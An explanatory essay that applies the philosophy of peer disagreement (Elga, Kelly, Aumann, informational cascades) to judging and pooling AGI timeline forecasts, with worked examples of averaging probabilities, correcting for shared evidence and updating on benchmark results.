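In his main argument, Elga imagines two friends who watch a long series of horse races and often disagree about which horse won. Suppose that each time they disagree, one friend is 70% confident that she is right. After 100 disagreements, she will believe that she was right about 70 times and her friend about 30 times, and conclude that she is the better judge. Elga finds it absurd for her to conclude this without having looked up a single result, even if she really is the better judge.

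Christensen uses a case of two doctors with one very ill patient to challenge the view that both people in a disagreement are being reasonable. One doctor gives theory A a 65% chance and theory B 35%, and the other reverses the numbers. If A is right, the patient needs an excruciating treatment. If the first doctor admits that his colleague's opinion has just as much support, he can hardly order that treatment merely because the 65% estimate for A is his own.

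Sometimes a person can keep their view despite disagreement. If the friend at the restaurant says that each share is $450, more than the whole bill, Christensen would dismiss the answer. He can do so because comparing a share with the total is much more reliable than mental arithmetic, and the friend evidently hasn't done it. His confidence alone wouldn't be enough, since people are often confident and wrong. Readers of AI forecasts can use similar checks. The researchers who put the automation of all tasks at 2047 and of all occupations at 2116 gave inconsistent answers, and a reader can trust their forecasts less for that reason without any view on when AGI will come.

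### The case for following the evidence

Kelly (2006), in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, rejects the view that peers who disagree should compromise. If two peers disagree, at least one has misjudged the evidence. The person who judged it correctly may keep their opinion, and the other should change theirs. The first person doesn't have to claim to be the better judge in general, just as one of two equally skilled chess players can play better in a particular game.

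One objection is that the person who misjudged the evidence feels just as sure. Kelly later accepted part of this objection in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (2011). He imagines a mathematician who finds a correct proof of a famous conjecture and shows it to several colleagues, each of whom independently calls it unsound. Although the proof is right, the mathematician should become less confident, because people make mistakes they can't see. On this "total evidence view", both the original evidence and other people's reactions to it count, and how much each counts depends on the case.

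Kelly still thinks that the equal weight view gives opinions too much influence. In one of his examples, the evidence supports a probability of 30%, but two peers misread it and arrive at 70% and 90%. They then split the difference at 80%. On the equal weight view, 80% is now the reasonable opinion, and the evidence that supports 30% no longer counts. Something similar happened with benchmark forecasts, where most panelists overlooked a steep trend and averaging their answers could not correct the error.

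Elga's horse-race argument is the most serious challenge to Kelly's position, since anyone who trusts their own reading of the evidence seems to end up crediting themselves with better judgment without checking. Kelly replies that he doesn't recommend 70% confidence in every dispute. The evidence sometimes favours you, sometimes favours your friend, and in a close race favours neither. This answers the charge of absurdity but gives less practical help, because people often can't tell which kind of dispute they are in, as Kelly had conceded in his earlier paper.

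The equal weight view seems to forbid having an opinion on nearly every interesting question, because clever, well-informed people disagree about them. Elga replies that we have fewer peers than we think. He describes Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and also about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these related questions, so she doesn't consider Beth as likely as herself to be right about abortion, and the equal weight view doesn't require her to give Beth's opinion the same weight as her own.

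The reply works, but it is risky to apply to AI timelines. People's views on AGI dates are linked to their views on whether automated researchers would speed up progress, how long trends last and how fast companies adopt new tools. Someone who expects AGI in 2028 could therefore decide that nobody who expects it in 2050 is a peer, and vice versa. Elga denies that his view permits this, because people who differ only a little on the related questions must still change their views a good deal. Unlike Ann and Beth, forecasters can also compare scored records on short-range AI questions. These records don't depend on anyone's view of 2050, although good results there may not carry over to AGI dates.

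Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, raises another problem for the equal weight view. Many able philosophers reject it, so its supporters seem obliged to doubt it themselves. *More hope for conciliationism*, a later defence of moving towards peers' views, acknowledges that the idea has had a largely negative reception. In practice, this doubt has a modest effect. Suppose you give an event a 20% chance and a peer says 60%. The equal weight view would take you to 40%. If you are only half sure of that view, and would otherwise stay at 20%, a compromise still takes you to 30%.

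Elga's and Kelly's positions lead to similar advice for most readers. Kelly agrees that as more peers reach their opinions independently, those opinions count for more relative to the original evidence and can eventually overwhelm it. A newcomer who has read a few essays on AI has little evidence to set against hundreds of forecasters. A specialist who has studied the models behind the forecasts has much more, and Kelly would let that person change their view less than Elga would.

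### Why honest people don't simply converge

*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) proves a theorem that seems to rule out lasting disagreement. Two people have a common prior if they would give the same probabilities when they had the same information. Even if each then learns something different, their new probabilities for an event must be equal if those probabilities are common knowledge. This condition is demanding because both people must know the two probabilities, know that the other knows them, know that the other knows that they know, and so on without end.

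An example adapted from one of Aumann's shows how this works. Someone draws a number from 1 to 4 at random, and Nadia and Omar each estimate the chance that it is 1 or 4. Nadia learns only whether the number is in the pair 1 and 2 or the pair 3 and 4. Omar learns only whether it is 4. The number is 1, so Nadia, who knows it is 1 or 2, estimates 1/2, and Omar, who knows it isn't 4, estimates 1/3. Their estimates differ even though each can work out the other's.

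Then they talk. Omar announces that his probability is 1/3, so it is now public that the number isn't 4. Nadia repeats that hers is 1/2. If the number had been 3, she would now have said 0, so Omar concludes that it is 1 or 2 and moves to 1/2 as well. He has learned from Nadia's probability without seeing her evidence. An outsider can learn something from METR's conclusion about Anthropic in the same way, even with the evidence removed.

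But forecasting groups don't meet the theorem's conditions. Long before there was much data on automated research, they disagreed about how powerful it would be, so they don't share a prior. Aumann saw that people who respect one another often disagree about probabilities, which seems to count against a common prior, but he thought the evidence was inconclusive because such people may suspect each other of systematic bias. Common knowledge also requires trust. A listener who suspects that a company leader's predicted date is partly a sales pitch won't treat it as an honest probability. The theorem also assumes that both people are considering the same event, but the groups define AGI differently.

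Kelly also points out that the theorem applies to people who know different things. It doesn't cover disputes between peers, because two people with the same prior and the same evidence would never have disagreed.

A bare number also hides how much evidence lies behind it. In another of Aumann's examples, people toss a coin without knowing how biased it is, and before the first toss they consider every degree of bias equally likely. After h heads in n tosses, the chance of heads on the next toss is

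(h + 1) / (n + 2)

Someone who has seen a coin land heads once may put the chance that the next toss will be heads at 2/3, and so may someone who has seen three heads and a tail. A listener who hears only "2/3" can't tell which of them has seen more tosses, and may reasonably give more weight to tosses they saw themselves. Aumann's theorem implies that the two people would eventually agree if they kept exchanging revised probabilities. Forecasting groups have few such exchanges, because they publish a number and return to it months later.

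### Two numbers for each question

A person who learns from others has to track two probabilities. Their own impression is what they would believe from the direct evidence alone. Aird (2021) explains in *Independent impressions* that this can include other people's reasons, but not the mere fact that those people hold an opinion. For example, a Metaculus user who points out an error in a chart can change someone's own impression, but the Metaculus median can't. The all-things-considered view includes everything, even medians and reputations.

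A person's own estimate can be far from the one they reach after allowing for their peers' views. In an example from *In defence of epistemic modesty*, someone gives a claim 80% on their own assessment but 60% after making that allowance. The 60% is the number to act on, because someone deciding whether to retrain for another job, for example, has no reason to ignore what other people know.

A person's own impression, before they average in anyone else's, is more useful to someone who is collecting opinions. Suppose Priya's own impression is that AGI by 2035 has a 20% chance, and Tom's is 60%. Each trusts the other's judgment as much as their own, so both should end up at 40%. But Priya speaks first, and Tom averages her 20% with his 60% and announces 40%. Priya takes that for Tom's own impression, averages it with hers and settles on 30%. Her opinion has now counted three times as much as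 his, only because she spoke first. If both had written down their own impressions before talking, they would have agreed on 40%.

Lewis (2017) defends an extreme version of deference, in which your own impression should count for no more than anyone else's. Even then, people need to form their own impressions and report them, because otherwise nobody would have anything to defer to.

### How six people can all repeat two people's clues

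The problem gets worse with more people. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) studies people who make a choice one after another. Each has some private information and can see what earlier people chose, but not why. An informational cascade starts when it becomes rational for someone to copy the earlier choices and ignore their own information.

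Suppose six people take turns predicting whether AGI will come "early" or "late", which are equally likely at the start. Each person has a private clue that is right 70% of the time, and anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin.

1. Person 1 has an early clue and says "early".
2. Person 2 also has an early clue and says "early".
3. Person 3 has a late clue. The two earlier answers outweigh it, leaving "early" with a 57% chance, so person 3 says "early".
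4. Person 4 has a late clue too, and realises that person 3 would have said "early" with either clue. Person 3's answer therefore adds nothing, and person 4 also says "early".
5. Persons 5 and 6 have late clues and reason in the same way.

All six said "early", but four of the six clues pointed to "late". Anyone who saw all six clues would give "early" only a 16% chance.

If p is the accuracy of each clue, the chance that a long line of people ends up copying the wrong answer is

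(2 − p)(1 − p) / [2(1 − p + p²)]

With p at 0.7, the chance that the line settles on the wrong answer is about 25%, however many people join it. If 25 people instead showed each other their clues and went with the majority, they would be wrong about 2% of the time.

Cascades break easily because they rest on so little information. If somebody published one more clue late in the sequence, no better than the others, person 7 would go back to relying on their own clue. This is one reason a single credible report can shift a whole community's opinion within days. The sudden shift may mean that the earlier consensus rested on little evidence, and doesn't prove that the report was strong.

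The model fits endorsements and headlines better than forecasting platforms, because a probability gives more information than a choice between two words. If person 3 had said "57%", a careful listener could have worked out that person 3's clue was "late". But a milder version of the same problem arises when forecasters adjust their numbers towards the crowd before entering them, and the median doesn't show who copied whom.

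People seem to have some ability to detect cascades. *Agenda setting and The Emperor's New Clothes* (Richardson, Davis and Keil, 2025) reports three experiments in which people did so by considering who spoke first and who had higher status. A reader of AI forecasts can look for cascades by checking the dates. If one respected group changes its forecast and three others follow within two weeks, those three may have found nothing new.

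### Combining three forecasts

Suppose that three groups give AGI by the end of 2035 a 10%, a 30% and a 70% chance. The plain average is

(10% + 30% + 70%) / 3 ≈ 37%

The other common method averages odds by multiplication. The three forecasts correspond to odds of 1/9, 3/7 and 7/3. Their geometric mean is the cube root of their product:

∛(1/9 × 3/7 × 7/3) = ∛(1/9) ≈ 0.48

Odds of 0.48 correspond to a probability of 0.48/1.48, or 32%.

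The plain average of the three forecasts is right if one group has the correct picture of AI progress and you have no idea which. Each forecast then has a one-in-three chance of being the one to use, so the rules of probability give each one equal weight.

The geometric mean makes more sense if each group has weighed the evidence with some error and you want a typical verdict. It also gives the same result whether the groups update on new evidence before or after you pool their forecasts. Suppose the new evidence is three times as likely if AGI will come by 2035 as if it won't. The geometric mean gives 59% in either order. Plain averaging gives 56% if the groups update first and 63% if you pool first, unless you also give more weight to the groups that had expected the evidence.

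An extreme forecast moves the geometric mean much more than the plain average. If the most sceptical group said 0.1% instead of 10%, the plain average would fall only from 37% to 33%, but the geometric mean would fall from 32% to 9%. That larger drop is appropriate if the group has evidence strong enough to justify odds of a thousand to one, but hardly anyone has such evidence about AGI dates. The groups also disagree largely about which picture of progress is right, above all about whether AI research will speed itself up. Both points favour using the plain average here, with the geometric mean as a check.

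Neither method adds up separate evidence. Suppose three people start at 50%, and each moves to 70% after finding different evidence. Both formulas give 70%, but the combined evidence justifies odds of (7/3)³, or a probability of 93%. Metaculus pushed its old weighted forecast away from 50% for this reason, with mixed results.

Other results on pooling favour taking a simple median, as in the 2022 tournament on existential risk, and leaving out weak forecasters, as in the 2026 contest between bots and professionals. None of these results shows which of the two formulas above is better, and there are no scores for AGI dates to test them against. The formulas differ by five points here, so the choice between them matters less than whether the groups answered the same question.

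### Matching the questions first

Suppose the group at 70% was forecasting AI that can do an AI researcher's job, while the other two meant AI that can do every desk job. Suppose you also think that if AI can do the researcher's job by 2035, there is a 50% chance it can do every desk job by then. AI that can do every desk job can also do a researcher's, so you halve the 70% to 35%. The three forecasts are now 10%, 30% and 35%. The plain average drops from 37% to 25%, and the geometric mean of the odds gives 23% instead of 32%. Both changes are much bigger than the change from switching formulas.

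It also helps to pool the groups' probabilities for a fixed year instead of their median dates. Averaging 2030 and 2050 gives 2040, but you can't work out from that date how likely AGI is by 2035, and it may be a year neither group considers especially likely.

The forecasts also need to use the same information. Elga gives the example of a weather forecaster who puts the chance of rain at 5%, not knowing that you have been seeding the clouds. Even if you trust her judgement completely, you should adopt the number she would give if she knew about the seeding. LEAP's experts gave their AGI dates in April and May 2026, before AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem and before METR's assessment of Anthropic. Someone who defers to them in December should try to estimate what they would say now. That estimate will be rough, but using their forecast unchanged means assuming that nothing since May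 would have changed their dates.

### Counting one report twice

Suppose the definitions do match, but the groups at 30% and 70% both raised their forecasts after reading the same report. If the report is wrong, both forecasts are too high, so the groups are partly one source. You could treat them as a single source and give them half the total weight between them. If you think only about half of what drives the two forecasts is shared, you could give them a combined weight between that and what they would get as two separate sources.

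| Treatment of the 10%, 30% and 70% forecasts | Plain average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Three separate sources | 37% | 32% |
| The 30% and 70% half shared (weights 40%, 30%, 30%) | 34% | 29% |
| The 30% and 70% as one source (weights 50%, 25%, 25%) | 30% | 25% |
| As one source, with the 10% first updated to 18% | 34% | 32% |

The last row allows for the group at 10% not having seen the report. If the report deserves a likelihood ratio of 2, that group's odds should double from 1/9 to 2/9, a probability of 18%. This nearly cancels the correction for shared evidence. So before lowering the weight of the groups that moved, it helps to know why the other group didn't. Its 10% should stand if it read the report and rejected it, but the forecast is out of date if the group hasn't been asked since the report came out.

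A worse kind of double counting happens when you have read the report too. Suppose your probability is 20% and you give the report a likelihood ratio of 2, which raises it to 33%. Then you see that two respected groups have raised their forecasts in response to it, and you count each change as another likelihood ratio of 2. You are now at 67%, but two of the three doublings of your odds came from hearing about the same report again. The groups may understand the report better than you do, but that would justify only a small further update.

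Kelly writes that "numbers mean little in the absence of independence", and gives an example from the philosopher G. A. Cohen. Cohen noticed that people of his generation who had studied at Oxford nearly all accepted a certain distinction between two kinds of truth, while most of those who had studied at Harvard rejected it. They had largely taken on their teachers' views, so you would learn more about the size of the two departments than about the distinction from counting how many people were on each side.

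### From an announcement to a date

Suppose a lab announces that its new model scored 80% on a benchmark of week-long office projects. (The numbers in this example are invented.) How much should that change someone's estimate of when AGI will arrive?

The forecaster begins with two scenarios. In the fast one, AGI has a 12% chance of arriving each year if it hasn't already arrived. In the slow one, the chance is 2%. The forecaster gives the fast scenario a 40% chance. Counting from the end of 2026, this makes AGI 37% likely by the end of 2035, with a median date of early 2042.

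1. **What did the forecaster expect by now?** Before the announcement, they would have given a score this high a 60% chance if the fast picture is right and a 20% chance if the slow one is.
2. **How surprising is it?** The likelihood ratio is 60/20, or 3, so a genuine score would raise the fast picture from 40% to 67%. If the score isn't genuine and no model has got that far, the fast picture should fall to 25%.
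3. **Will it hold up?** The lab used its own scaffold, so the forecaster gives the score a 75% chance of surviving an outside check. The fast picture then gets 0.75 × 67% + 0.25 × 25%, which is 56%.
4. **Does the skill bear on AGI?** The forecaster sees a 50% chance that this benchmark can't distinguish the fast picture from the slow one, perhaps because its tasks are much tidier than real office work. That halves the update, leaving the fast picture at 48%.

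The median moves about two and a half years earlier, from early 2042 to mid-2039. This is a large change for one benchmark, and it depends on the result having surprised the forecaster. The next table compares this result with a score the forecaster already expected.

| | Surprising score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the score by now, fast picture | 60% | 95% |
| Chance of the score by now, slow picture | 20% | 85% |
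| Likelihood ratio if genuine | 3 | 1.12 |
| Chance that it holds up | 75% | 97% |
| Fast picture afterwards (40% before) | 48% | 41% |
| AGI by end of 2035 (37% before) | 42% | 38% |
| Median date (early 2042 before) | Mid-2039 | Autumn 2041 |

The expected score is more likely to be genuine, but it moves the median by only about four months because the forecaster had already allowed for it when choosing the original date. If the date had passed without any model reaching the expected score, the same calculation would have moved the median later by about four and a half years.

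The same reasoning applies to real results. The AI Digest's respondents forecast the top FrontierMath score of 2025 almost exactly, so anyone who had shared their forecast had little reason to change their AGI date when the score came out, however dramatic the headlines were. The olympiad gold medal gave the superforecasters more reason to change theirs, because they had thought it very unlikely.

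The first step, recording expected scores in advance, is the easiest to skip and the hardest to do honestly afterwards, because most results look predictable once they have happened. A forecaster who writes down a few each January can compare them with the year's announcements, and is less likely to react to ten expected results as if each were a surprise. Moving a forecast by four months in the same direction each time would shift it by more than three years.

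### When to defer and when to judge alone

Deferring makes most sense for someone new to the subject and for questions that resolve soon. Pooled forecasts of next year's benchmark scores have a track record. They have often been too low, but a newcomer can correct for that by extending the trend. The newcomer's own impression adds very little. Elga thinks that if 99 equally able people get one answer to an arithmetic problem and you get another, you should become extremely confident that the others are right.

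Even on short-term questions, a specialist sometimes has good reason to disagree with the crowd. A forecaster who knows that a leading model's score is about to come out, or who notices that the crowd has misread the resolution criteria, should trust that information over the median forecast. But they should be able to name something specific that the crowd lacks. A strong feeling that the crowd is wrong isn't enough, because people who think it is wrong in the opposite direction have that feeling too.

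For AGI itself, the case for deference is weaker because no group has shown that it can forecast that far ahead. But a newcomer has no record either, so their own guess is no better, and it makes sense to defer to the spread of forecasts rather than to any one group's median. 80,000 Hours takes roughly this approach. Its review gives every group some weight, concludes that AGI before 2030 is a realistic possibility that many experts doubt, and then relies mostly on direct reasoning about what drives AI progress. The review also warns against treating disagreement as permission to ignore the risk, since you wouldn't board a plane that 30% of experts said would explode just because the other 70% said it wouldn't.

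Someone who has studied those drivers closely can reasonably count their own impression as one more group's forecast. Suppose a specialist's impression is a 50% chance of AGI by 2035, and the three groups above average 34% after allowing for the shared report. If the specialist's impression gets a quarter of the weight, their all-things-considered view is 38%. The specialist should use 38% when making plans, and give 50% when a panel asks for a forecast.
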